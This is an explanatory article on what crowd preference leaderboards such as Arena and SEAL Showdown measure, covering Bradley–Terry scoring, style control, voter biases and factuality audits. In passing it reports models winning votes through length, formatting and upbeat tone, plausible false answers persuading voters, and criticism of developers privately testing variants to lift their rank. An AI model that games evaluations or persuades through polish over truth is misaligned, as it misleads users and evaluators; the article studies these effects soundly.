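# Whether crowd preference rankings of AI models measure capability, helpfulness or safety

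## How votes become a ranking, and how to tell what it measures

A crowd preference ranking orders AI models by how often members of the public prefer their answers. A visitor to a website types a question, reads two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and votes for the better one. The website uses millions of these votes to calculate a score for each model. The best known of these rankings is Arena, which started as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026. It mostly ranks large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

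Companies publicize their LMArena rankings. When Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, presented Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025, he announced that it ranked first on every LMArena leaderboard, ZDNet Korea reports. The votes show only that people who saw two answers tended to pick Gemini's, though an audience may take the result to mean that the model is capable, helpful or even safe. Whether the ranking shows anything more depends on how the votes become a score and what else correlates with that score.

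### Origins and the case for votes

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened the site in the spring of 2023. They were building a chatbot and had concluded that existing public tests could not measure how useful people would find it. ZDNet Korea's summary of a paper by Sam Hind of the University of Manchester describes two alternatives they considered. Ion Stoica, one of the founders, asked experts to grade answers, but almost all of them declined for lack of time. The team also considered having one AI model grade the others, but the AI judge favoured long answers and struggled with mathematics and reasoning. They turned to the public partly because of these problems, but Anastasios Angelopoulos, another founder and now the chief executive, also defends the choice on principle. He thinks people without doctorates can have opinions worth counting.

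The strongest case for votes starts with the limits of conventional benchmarks, which are fixed lists of questions with an answer key. Once a list is public, it can leak into the text that developers train on, and a model's score may then rise without the model getting any better at other questions. Many requests also have no answer key. Nobody can write down the correct toast for a brother's wedding, but the person giving it can compare two drafts and choose the one they prefer. Arena's users ask about things they want at that moment, and the hidden model names keep them from voting for a brand. Some voters are careless, but random carelessness favours no particular model. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the founders' paper on the method, relies heavily on these fresh and varied prompts. In an LMArena funding announcement (2026), Angelopoulos argued that nobody can find out how useful a model is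 until ordinary people have tried it on their own tasks.

The freshness of the prompts is hard to dispute. MessengerBot's *Chatbot Arena Explained*, a vendor's blog post that relays Arena's own analysis, reports that about 75% of each day's prompts from May to December 2024 differed meaningfully from all prompts on earlier days. That figure is second-hand, but Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a page on a set of 128,287 such comparisons, also notes that different pairs of models almost never receive the same prompt. The other half of the case, that the person asking is the best judge of the answer, looks less secure, since it may well fail for a tax question even though it holds for a wedding toast.

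The project became a company in April 2025 and began selling evaluations that September. By January 2026 it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, and LMArena named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with. In June 2026 Arena (2026) reported an annualised run rate of $100 million, more than 10 million monthly users and more than 82 million votes. Arena therefore does business with companies whose models it ranks. This does not prove the scores wrong, and Arena has released the code that computes them, but it gives outsiders a reason to examine the procedure closely, including the private testing of unreleased variants that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) criticises.

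### From one battle to a score

Arena calls a single comparison a battle. The visitor writes a prompt, and the platform picks two models and shows their answers as Model A and Model B. The visitor may continue the conversation with both, then presses one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*). The platform shows the models' names only after the vote. Because the platform picks the models, visitors can't pair a favourite with a weak opponent.

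In March 2026 Arena started turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly drawn models, and it has counted those votes in its rankings since 12 May, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). The prompts in these battles are longer and harder, with more coding, and the votes include only A-or-B choices. Before ranking the models, Arena removes battles in which an answer revealed its model's identity, as well as votes from users whose voting pattern looks arbitrary.

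To the votes that remain Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives every contestant one number for its strength and derives the chance of winning from the difference between two numbers. On Arena's scale it reads:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B) / 400))

If two models have equal scores, the formula gives each a 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%, chance of winning. A lead of 100 points raises the higher-scoring model's chance to 64%, a lead of 200 to 76%, and a lead of 400 to 91%. The constants 10 and 400 come from chess ratings and only set the size of a point. Adding 1,000 to every score would not change any of the predictions.

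Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to calculate scores from votes. If A and B were the only two models and A took 64 votes out of 100, the scores that make this record most probable would be 100 points apart. With 427 models there are 90,951 possible pairs, and the program searches for the single set of scores that makes all the recorded votes together most probable. These scores also give predictions for pairs that have never met. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the predicted share for A against C is 76%. This assumes that the public's preferences can be represented on a single scale. If people preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores could fit all three preferences.

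Press reports often call the result an Elo score, after the chess system, which adjusts ratings after each game. But in December 2023 Arena moved to the Bradley–Terry model, which is fitted to all the votes at once. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) gives a mathematical reason to prefer this method. Unlike game-by-game updating, it converges on the true strengths, if true strengths exist.

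On 22 November 2026 the Text Arena, as Arena (2026) published it, ranked 427 models on 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points. The formula turns its lead over four other models into these expected results:

| Opponent | Arena score | Gap to the leader | Leader's expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (2nd) | 1,520 | 7 | 51% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (15th) | 1,493 | 34 | 55% |
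| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,436 | 91 | 63% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1,305 | 222 | 78% |

The first-place model should therefore beat the fifteenth only slightly more than half the time. The gap was similar in the week to 11 October, when the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) recorded 1,525 points for first place and 1,488 for sixteenth, which again implies an expected win rate of about 55%.

Many votes name no winner, which affects how to interpret an expected share of 55%. A table that Arena published shortly before 18 November lists the leader with 4,273 votes, and Arena's version without ties keeps 3,309 of them. The proportion is similar for the models just below, so excluding ties removes roughly a quarter of the votes. The usual coding, which Stanford AIMS Lab shows for its dataset, counts a win as 1, a loss as 0 and a tie as one half. With this coding, an expected share of 55% means roughly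 42 wins, 33 losses and 25 battles without a winner in every hundred.

### How firm a rank is, and what it is relative to

Each score has a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in which votes came in. The range narrows as the number of votes grows. Gemini 4 Argon scored 1,525 ± 9 points on 4,892 votes in the October week, and 1,522 ± 5 on 20,779 votes in the November table. Having about four times as many votes cut the width nearly in half, which is about what we would expect from random sampling. On the board for multi-turn conversations, the leader had only 605 votes, and Arena gave it a score of 1,564 ± 25.

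Arena lists each model's rank with a rank spread, the best and worst places the model could hold given every model's interval. Arena defines the best place as one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper end lies above this model's lower end. In the November table, a Moonshot model in 24th place, with 3,995 votes, had a spread from 9th to 50th. A Google model in 21st place, with 132,181 votes, had a spread from 13th to 31st.

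Arena uses a generous rule for ties, counting two models as tied when their rank spreads overlap. The leader's spread ran from 1 to 3 and the fourth model's from 3 to 10, so the two tie even though their score intervals do not overlap.

A new model's rank calls for particular caution. University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports a study in which Bradley–Terry rankings were accurate only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons; otherwise a new model could appear stronger than it should. If Arena tested a model anonymously before release, it labels the model "preliminary" until the model has enough new votes. This label and the interval both give some warning, but a reader who sees only that a model is "number one" misses them.

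Another nine million votes would make the scores more precise by narrowing their intervals, but the scores would still describe how models fare against these opponents, on these prompts, with these voters. Different prompts can narrow the gaps between models or change their order. On 22 November, Arena (2026) also ranked the models on software and IT prompts alone, which accounted for about a third of the votes. Gemini 4 Carbon led second place by 1 point in that ranking, compared with 7 in the overall one.

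The voters change as well, and their standards appear to have risen along with the models. Chen and colleagues studied 1,260,967 blind votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Across all battles, that share barely moved, from 19.4% to 20.6%, even though the models on the platform improved a great deal over the same period. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023.

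The stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, which is good for the ranking. Choosing between two answers seems to be steadier than judging whether an answer is good enough. But an Arena score cannot show whether users are satisfied, because the formula uses only differences, and two poor answers can produce the same difference as two excellent ones.

### Capability, helpfulness and safety in one answer

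Suppose a user asks how to stop a circuit breaker from tripping whenever the heater is on. The heater draws 1,500 watts, and other devices on the same 120-volt circuit draw 400. One model calculates that together they draw 15.8 amps on a 15-amp breaker, and gives clear, numbered steps for replacing it with a 20-amp one.

Capability is what a model can do correctly when it tries, judged by results. The answer does well on capability: its diagnosis and arithmetic are right, and the breaker will stop tripping. Helpfulness is how far the answer advances what the user is trying to achieve, whether or not the user can tell at once. The answer's helpfulness is more doubtful, because the user wants a warm room and could have had one in a minute, at no cost, by plugging the heater into another circuit. Safety is the avoidance of harm to the user or to others. The answer fails badly on safety, since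 the wire behind a 15-amp breaker is often too thin for 20 amps and can overheat inside the wall.

If the other model in the battle replies only that the user should call an electrician, that reply is safe and slightly helpful, but it shows almost nothing about what the model can do. The user's single vote combines judgements of safety, helpfulness and capability, with weights that the user never states and may not be aware of. The user also votes before touching the breaker. The founders' case is weakest here, because someone who knew enough about wiring to judge the first answer would probably not have needed to ask.

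### Three tests of validity

Validity is the degree to which a score supports the claim someone makes from it, so it depends on the claim. Arena heads its text board with the question "Which model is the best at everyday chat?", and the votes measure that almost directly. Claims that a high score means capability, helpfulness or safety need evidence beyond the votes. Psychologists, who have long had to check whether a questionnaire measures intelligence, look for three kinds of evidence.

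The most familiar test is whether scores agree with other measures of the same property (the technical term is convergent validity). If Arena scores measure capability, models with higher scores should also do better on problems with checkable answers. But almost any two measures will agree across the whole list, because it runs from the small open models of 2023 to the frontier models of November 2026, and nearly everything about language models improved together over those years. It is more informative to compare closely ranked models, for instance the top fifteen, where 34 points separate first from last and where someone choosing a model is likely to be looking.

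A score also needs discriminant validity, which means it should be distinguishable from measures of other things. If Arena scores followed the length of answers as closely as their correctness, nobody could call them a measure of correctness, even if they agreed well with an exam. Arena's style control is meant to secure this separation by estimating how length and formatting affect votes and removing that effect from the score. Similarly, a score that rises with capability but does not depend on whether answers are dangerous is not measuring safety, even if the newest models also happen to be the safest.

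Prediction is the most demanding test of a ranking. People who pick the higher-ranked model should later get more work done, come away with fewer false beliefs, or suffer less harm, depending on which property the score is supposed to measure. A vote contains no information about these outcomes, because the user casts it before acting on the answer. The evidence has to come from what happens later, such as whether the code runs. Arena has begun to collect some on a separate leaderboard for agents (models that use tools to work through long tasks), where it records behaviour such as whether users download the files a model has made.

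## What moves a vote: the voter, the prompt and the presentation of the answer

The Bradley–Terry formula contains only the two models' scores. It has no term for who is voting, what they asked or how the answers look, yet all of these affect votes. In the unadjusted ranking, these effects end up in either the models' scores or the scatter around them. Researchers inside and outside Arena have measured several of these effects, and Arena now estimates some of them and removes them from the scores.

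### Who votes, and what they ask

Outsiders know little about Arena's voters. Chen and colleagues, who used a battle log from August 2024 to study rising standards, report that each entry contains the two models, the vote, the time, the prompt's language and length, some labels for its content and difficulty, and a code for the voter. The code comes from the voter's network address, so two people who share a router count as one voter, and someone who votes both at home and at work probably counts as two. The log does not include age, education or occupation.

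Technical questions clearly account for a good part of a ranking that Arena presents as being about everyday chat. In slides on *Chatbot Arena*, the founders counted about 280,000 coding votes among the first 1.5 million, or 19%. In November 2025 Arena put about a third of all prompts in its "hard" category and only 5.5% in its "expert" category, which it selects for specificity and the depth of reasoning required. A year later, prompts about software and IT drew about a third of the votes. The categories differ, and Arena tightened its coding category in October 2025 by removing prompts that merely resembled code, so these figures don't show a trend.

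Arena also changes the mix of prompts by limiting how many votes it keeps for the ones visitors send most often. When Arena described this rule in July 2025, the rule removed around 10% of all votes.

The mix of prompts can change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A wins 80% of its battles against model B on coding questions but only 20% on requests for help with a letter. If 60% of prompts concern code and the rest concern letters, A wins 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56% overall, a lead of about 42 rating points. If the proportions are reversed, A wins 44% and trails by about 42 points, even though the models and the voters' preferences are the same.

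Polling a different crowd can show how much the choice of voters matters. In September 2025 Scale AI, a data-labelling company, opened a rival ranking called SEAL Showdown, whose voters come from its own network of contributors. In Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), a Scale product manager says that they vote unpaid and regard free access to expensive models as a perk.

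Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes this panel in far more detail than anyone has described Arena's voters. About 32% of the users live in Asia, 25% in North America and 20% in Europe. Their median age is 31, and almost 89% have attended or are attending college. Each person may hold only one verified account. Heavy voters have little weight, since users with fewer than 20 battles account for 95% of the total. About 65% of the prompts are in English. Coding makes up 12.4% of the prompts and reasoning problems 4%. Most of the rest is ordinary conversation, general questions and requests for text.

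Scale AI advertises its ranking as representative, unlike leaderboards that depend on hobbyists and tech enthusiasts. This is a competitor's marketing claim, and Scale's own users are hardly representative of the public. They are young and highly educated, and some may judge AI answers for a living. The comparison is still useful because they are a different crowd and ask a different mix of questions.

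Statistical corrections explain at least part of the apparent difference in taste between Arena's and Showdown's voters. Gemini 2.5 Pro led every Arena leaderboard in May 2025, but on Showdown's table of 20 September it came seventh by score, behind GPT-5 Chat, GPT-4.1 and four versions of Claude. Some of those competitors were newer. More importantly, Scale had corrected Showdown's scores for answer length, formatting and loading time, and Gemini ranked first there before the correction. A proper comparison would need both rankings to use the same model versions, in the same weeks, with the same corrections.

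Showdown also provides an example of how the mix of prompts affects rankings. Scale compared Claude models that reason at length before answering with the same models answering directly. The reasoning versions did better on difficult prompts, but these were too rare to give them an overall advantage. They might well have come out ahead on a leaderboard with harder questions.

OpenAI's models show a wider gap between versions. In its *SEAL Showdown* post of November 2025, Scale AI called it surprising that users consistently ranked GPT-5 well below other models. By early March 2026, GPT-5 Chat ranked 8th among the 26 models on Scale AI's board, while GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting ranked 24th. The equivalent versions of GPT-5.2 ranked 1st and 11th. Formatting may be part of the cause. Scale AI had already noticed that two older OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, often returned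 plain text without headings or lists, and that models of this kind tended to rank lower.

### Length, layout and tone

Voters tend to choose the longer answer. On Showdown, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won only 20%. (A token is usually a word or part of a word.) Longer answers may win because they are better, so Arena uses style control to separate the effect of length from that of quality. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the research organisation that then ran Arena, explains the method.

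Style control adds terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

ln(P(A wins) / P(B wins)) = a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins. On the right, a and b are the strengths of the two models, as before. Each z measures how far A's answer exceeds B's in one of four features: length in tokens, headings, lists and bold passages. Each coefficient γ measures how strongly voters respond to the matching feature. The program estimates the coefficients and the strengths together from the votes.

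For length, LMSYS calculates

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

and then normalises the result so that the features are comparable. Dividing by the sum turns an absolute difference into a relative one. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 20/1,020, or about 0.02. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 20/60, or about 0.33, although the gap is again 20 tokens.

The regression can distinguish a strong model from a wordy one because each model's answers vary in length. If models win more often when their answers are longer than the opponent's, the length coefficient rises, and a habitually wordy model is credited only with the wins that length does not explain.

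LMSYS found a coefficient of 0.249 for length, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If LMSYS normalised in the usual way, by dividing by the standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival gains the equivalent of about 43 Arena points. With that advantage, the longer answer would win 56% of the time between two equally strong models. In November 2026, 34 points separated first place from fifteenth, although voters' taste for length may have changed since 2024.

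The coefficients depend on which features the analyst includes. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists also tend to be long, and the lists then received credit for the length. The choice of features also affected the ranks that LMSYS calculated in August 2024:

| Model | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
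|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Before the correction, two "mini" models were level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After it, the leader kept its place, but Grok-2 mini fell twelve places and Claude 3 Opus rose six. On the harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose into a tie for first after the correction, while Grok-2 mini dropped from 5th to 13th.

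In the table, correcting for formatting helped Claude 3 Opus far more than correcting for length, even though length has the larger coefficient. This can happen because a coefficient measures how voters respond on average, while a model's gain or loss also depends on how unusual its answers are. Claude 3 Opus may have used little formatting compared with its rivals.

Scale AI found the same tastes in its own panel and added a correction for loading time. Its users tended to prefer the answer that took longer to arrive, and Scale suspects that people take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. The users could be right, because models that reason before answering are slower and sometimes better. When Scale corrected for loading time alone, the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 2nd to 7th. If some of its extra quality came from the extra time, the correction removed the credit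 for that quality along with the bias.

In April 2025 Arena extended the method to tone. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues used the AI model Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort answers into five classes, from very negative to very positive. They also counted emojis. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat them in 54% of battles, which the researchers attributed to prompts such as "Roast me", where the user wants an insult.

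Those win rates don't account for which models wrote the answers, and a cheerful model may also be a stronger one. The regression, which controls for the models and the other style features, shows a smaller effect of tone, with coefficients of 0.029 for very positive and −0.026 for neutral, compared with 0.238 for length. The coefficient for emojis was close to zero. Still, when Chen, Chiang and colleagues corrected for tone and formatting together, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose. Developers can also tune a model's tone deliberately.

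Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, tried to predict votes from the substance of an answer. They selected 1,367 mathematical and logical questions from Arena, had AI judges score the answers on twelve traits, and trained a statistical model to predict the human vote from these scores. Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the traits that contributed most to the predictions.

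This is a fairly good sign for the votes, at least on questions where users can often check the result. Correctness matters, even allowing for mistakes by the AI judges that decided what was correct. The result for plausibility is less reassuring, because Li and colleagues define it as whether an explanation sounds right, regardless of whether it is true. The exact order of the traits is not very reliable, because the results changed with the judge. Plausibility mattered more than correctness when GPT-4o was the judge, but correctness came first when the judge was Gemini or the open model OLMo. Brevity counted against an answer when Gemini did the scoring and in its favour when OLMo did.

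Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, treats the votes as if they were purchases and estimates what users value in a model. Improvements in model intelligence explain 61% of the estimated gain to the average user and 71% of the gain for coding. The remaining 39% of the average user's gain comes from other sources.

### What style control leaves in, and what it takes out

Style control removes only the effects of the features on its list. If voters reward a confident manner, a joke or a compliment, and that feature isn't listed, the model keeps the points it gains. Arena can add features, as it did for tone, but somebody has to decide which ones belong. LMSYS acknowledges that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation, and mentions words typical of refusals as one feature an analyst could add. Adding them would give models back some of the points they lose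 by declining requests, but regression can't determine whether declining is a matter of style or of substance.

Style control also treats good and bad uses of a feature alike. A numbered list helps someone who is replacing a tap washer, but it can also make a faulty proof look orderly, so that the reader is less likely to notice the step that doesn't follow. The regression counts each as one list and subtracts the same average amount for both, without checking whether either answer is true. The model with the faulty proof may keep most of the advantage its layout gave it, while the model with the useful instructions loses points it deserved.

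LMSYS also points out that, on a reasoning problem, an answer that works through the steps tends to be both longer and more often right, so the length term includes some of the effect of being right. LMSYS's data came from ordinary use, where length and quality vary together, and it hoped to run randomised trials later. In such a trial, voters could see the same content in two layouts, and any difference in votes would come from the layout.

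There is also evidence that one set of coefficients does not suit every task. In August 2025 Arena noticed that style affected votes differently on its search leaderboard, where models look things up on the web, than in ordinary chat. It returned to the plain Bradley–Terry model for that leaderboard while it studied the difference. The effect of style could also vary within ordinary chat, since people surely want different amounts of formatting in a recipe and a condolence letter.

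Arena can reasonably defend counting presentation in its scores, because presentation is part of what makes an answer useful. When LMSYS introduced style control, it remarked that "it's not just what you say, but how you say it". Someone with a tripped circuit breaker gets more help from five clear steps than from a dense paragraph with the same content. A score that excluded presentation would be a worse measure of helpfulness.

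The reply works for helpfulness but not for capability. The number of bold phrases in a model's answers has no bearing on whether it can solve harder problems than its rival, so the corrected score is better evidence of that. Someone choosing a model to check a contract should look at the corrected ranking first, though someone choosing one to write customer emails might prefer the uncorrected ranking. When a model's two rankings differ by many places, as Grok-2 mini's did, a buyer can see how much of its appeal depends on presentation.

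### Biases from the set-up

Some influences on votes have nothing to do with the answers. Arena found two in Battles in Direct, the battles it inserts into ordinary one-model chats. Voters favoured Model A, the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same organisation as the model they had been chatting with before the battle.

If Arena assigns the sides at random, every model benefits from the left-hand position about equally often. This position bias then adds noise and pulls the scores slightly closer together, but it should not change their order. The same-organisation advantage could change the order. Suppose most people on the site choose to chat with models from one large company. When a battle interrupts these chats, that company's models would often have the advantage, and a model from a small start-up almost never would. Popularity would then influence the votes, which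 the anonymous format is supposed to prevent.

Arena corrected for both biases in May 2026, when it began to count these votes. As with style control, it added terms to the Bradley–Terry fit, one for the left-hand position in these battles and one for a shared organisation, and their coefficients absorb the average advantage. The correction applies to the text, vision, search and document leaderboards. Arena's changelog doesn't report the size of either effect, so outsiders cannot tell how much the uncorrected bias would have changed the scores.

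The same-organisation effect may also be partly genuine. Users may have picked a company's model because they like its manner, which they then recognise in another of the company's models. A model may also continue a conversation more smoothly when another model from the same company wrote the earlier turns. If so, that smoothness is useful to the user, and correcting for the effect removes some real quality too, much as the length term does with careful reasoning.

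This problem arises in every Showdown battle because one of the two models is always the one the user was already talking to. Scale AI therefore includes a term for the incumbent in its regression.

### Whether the votes fit on one scale

These corrections all assume that each model has a single strength that stays the same across opponents, voters and dates. Several studies have tested this assumption on Arena's votes.

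Changes in voters over time could be a problem for the rankings. Chen and colleagues found that voters grew stricter even with models that could not have changed, namely dated versions that a company had promised to leave alone and open models whose files are public. They describe a voter as someone who presses "both are bad" if neither answer meets a minimum standard and otherwise picks the better one. A higher standard should then produce more rejections without changing which answer is better.

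The 2024 votes fit this pattern. Rejections rose while the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed level. In fourteen pairs of models that were often compared in both 2023 and 2024, the share of rejections rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair.

Individual voters became harsher as well. Among 24,508 voter codes that appeared over at least a month, the rejection rate rose by 1.90 percentage points a month. People who joined later were also stricter from their first recorded vote. The rise persisted in each of the seven most common languages and on easy English prompts, so harder questions are an unlikely explanation. They remain possible because the log contains labels for the prompts but not their text, and people may have brought more demanding tasks that received the same labels.

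Rising standards can still narrow the gaps between models, because a battle without a winner counts as half a win for each. If the stronger model in a pair wins 60% of the decisive votes and there are no ordinary ties, a 15.5% rejection rate gives it an overall share of 58.5%, or a lead of 59 points. A 23.3% rejection rate lowers its share to 57.7% and its lead to 54 points. The drift that Chen and colleagues found could therefore shrink a lead of this size by about a tenth, but would not reverse it.

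Similarity between models can also make a single scale inaccurate. If A's odds against B are 2 to 1 and B's odds against C are 2 to 1, a single scale implies odds of 4 to 1 for A against C. This multiplication rule follows from Luce's choice axiom (1959), which holds that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. Choice theorists have long known that the rule is likely to fail when some options are more similar than others. A listener choosing between a symphony and a piano sonata follows taste, so a slightly better recording of the symphony won't change many minds. Between two recordings of the same symphony, the slightly better one should win much more often.

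Language models come in families, so the same thing could happen on Arena. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this by multiplying the gap between two models by an extra number, k:

ln(P(A wins) / P(B wins)) = k × (a − b)

The parameter k is fixed at 1 for unrelated models and estimated for related ones, where a value above 1 means that the votes are more lopsided than the scores imply. On 1.14 million decisive votes up to August 2024, k was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes within one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. For instance, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their records against shared opponents implied 60.3%.

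A k of 1.37 turns a predicted 55% into 57%, and 70% into 76%. The estimate for versions is uncertain, with an interval from 1.20 to 1.76, and it depends on how the researchers treat ties. When Bakshi and colleagues counted ties as half wins, as Arena does, the three values fell to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. A smaller set of votes from 2025, on newer models, gave 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. The effect is probably real, but it is modest when ties are counted the way Arena counts them for its published scores.

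This effect hardly changes the ranking, because multiplying a gap by a number above 1 widens it without changing which model is ahead. When the researchers refitted the scores with their correction, the order of the leaderboard barely moved. The effect matters more to a developer who wants to know whether a new version improves on the old one, because the uncorrected scores put the odds between related models about 9% too close to even and so understate any improvement or decline.

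Votes between two models tended to be more decisive when the models' answers were more alike in wording and formatting. Similarity of meaning was a weaker predictor of decisive votes. This pattern fits the idea that voters skip what two answers share and decide on the few details that differ.

A theory of limited attention predicts the opposite. According to Bakshi and colleagues, Xing (2026) starts from the idea that voters do not examine every comparison closely, uses the same kind of multiplier for each pair, and also finds that Arena votes violate the one-score rule overall. If inattentive voters guess when answers are hard to tell apart, votes between near-copies should be closer to 50–50 than the scores imply. Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between related models were further from 50–50 than the scores imply. Inattention may still contribute to ties, since a voter who sees no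 difference can press "tie" instead of guessing. Versions of the same model tied in 44% of their battles, compared with 35% for unrelated pairs.

Disagreement between voters might also explain the result for related models. If some users love a family's manner and others dislike it, that taste affects every battle against models outside the family but not battles between two of its members, so a direct contest between relatives looks more decisive. Bakshi and colleagues cannot separate this explanation from the one about shared details. The effect remained when they let each model's score vary across 20 topics, so differences between broad subjects do not fully explain it.

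Disagreement of this kind is a more serious problem for a ranking than drifting standards or family resemblance, because it can affect which model deserves to come first. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues argue in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) that a single Bradley–Terry score can systematically misrepresent users who want different things from a model. They use social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences, to design leaderboards that remain stable when users differ. In the invented example of code and letters, the combined score put A 42 points ahead, so anyone who relied on it for help with a letter would have chosen the model that loses four out of five letter battles.

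## Whether voters reward true answers

A voter can see at once whether an answer is fluent and well organised, but checking whether it is true takes time or expertise. Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data to AI developers, describes an Arena battle about cake pans. The winning answer treated a 9-inch round pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, while the losing answer correctly said that they hold different amounts. The round pan covers about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. A voter could work this out with a calculator, but would have to suspect an error first, and a confident answer gives little reason to suspect one.

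*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports the same difficulty among people evaluating chatbot answers, who recognised fewer errors when the answers were more plausible and fluent.

Knowing the subject helps voters spot false answers. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked the facts in 50 conversations in which users had chosen between answers. It found only 12 responses with factual claims, and 9 of those contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book attributed to a real author. Two users picked the option with the most mistakes, while another, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. The sample is tiny, but the contrast fits the idea that voters punish only the errors they can recognize.

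### Experiments on spotting a wrong answer

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice that an assistant keeps misleading them. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of them with an advisor, usually a language model, and could change their answers. The researchers told the model which option to defend, making it always right, always wrong, or right half the time.

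Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. They learned which model to trust, following the always-right model 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Participants who never saw the correct answers did not learn this. The always-wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. This suggests that people can't tell a reliable adviser from an unreliable one by conversation alone. It isn't evidence that they prefer falsehoods, because Jones and colleagues treat those two models as equally persuasive. Arena voters are in a similar position to the participants who never saw the correct answers, because the site never reveals them.

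The experiments probably exaggerate the problem for Arena. The researchers chose questions that people tend to get wrong, and students in a trial run scored 47%, slightly below what guessing would give. The always-wrong model's answers were also meant to mislead, and few models on Arena give such answers. A battle on Arena shows two answers, and if they contradict each other, the voter knows that at least one is wrong.

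Contradictions help some people judge a model's answers. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants questioned a language model before judging its answer. Some got it to contradict itself and generally ended up with little confidence in what it had told them. But overall, the researchers found no evidence that people who questioned the model were more accurate than the model alone.

### Arena's factuality audit

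On 14 July 2026 Arena published an audit of its own battles, reasoning that votes may miss errors because checking facts by hand is slow. Arena took a random sample of battles and split each answer into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false on their own. It kept only the claims that someone could check on the web. For example, it kept claims about the US president's age but excluded claims that he is doing a good job and claims about characters the model had invented for a story.

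AI agents with search tools look up each remaining claim and estimate the probability that it is true. Arena calibrates these estimates against a set of claims already checked, so about 80% of the claims rated 80% likely should be true. It then averages the probabilities within each answer. The answer with the higher average wins the fact comparison, and a larger gap counts as a stronger win.

| | Text Arena | Search Arena |
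|---|---|---|
| Battles audited | about 130,000 | about 40,000 |
| Claims checked | over 1.3 million | over 700,000 |
| Average claims per answer | 5 | nearly 10 |
| Battles with a checkable claim | 76% | 88% |
| Claims judged true | 87% | 89% |

At 87% accuracy per claim, many answers still contain a mistake. If errors were independent, an answer with five claims would be fully correct only about half the time (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). Errors probably cluster in the harder answers, so the real share of fully correct answers should be higher. Models were most accurate in mathematics and least accurate on legal and government questions.

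Arena compared the models' factuality scores with their preference scores and found a weak positive correlation. It called the two signals "largely orthogonal", meaning that a model's popularity with voters is a poor guide to how accurate its claims are.

As Arena gives more weight to facts, OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models rise or hold steady in the rankings. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fall or hold steady, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 drop sharply. Preference scores have risen over time at nearly every company, but only OpenAI's models have also become steadily more factual. Google's most factual models were still the older Gemini 2.5 series. Grok 4.1 was much less factual than the preceding version of Grok 4, although later versions recovered some of the loss.

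Most of the models that lead on votes lose points as the weight on facts increases. We would see this even if voters ignored facts, because when two measures are only weakly related, the models at the top of one are usually closer to average on the other. The drop therefore doesn't show that voters reward falsehood. Votes and accuracy are slightly positively correlated, which suggests that accuracy helps a little or that better models tend to be both more accurate and more appealing.

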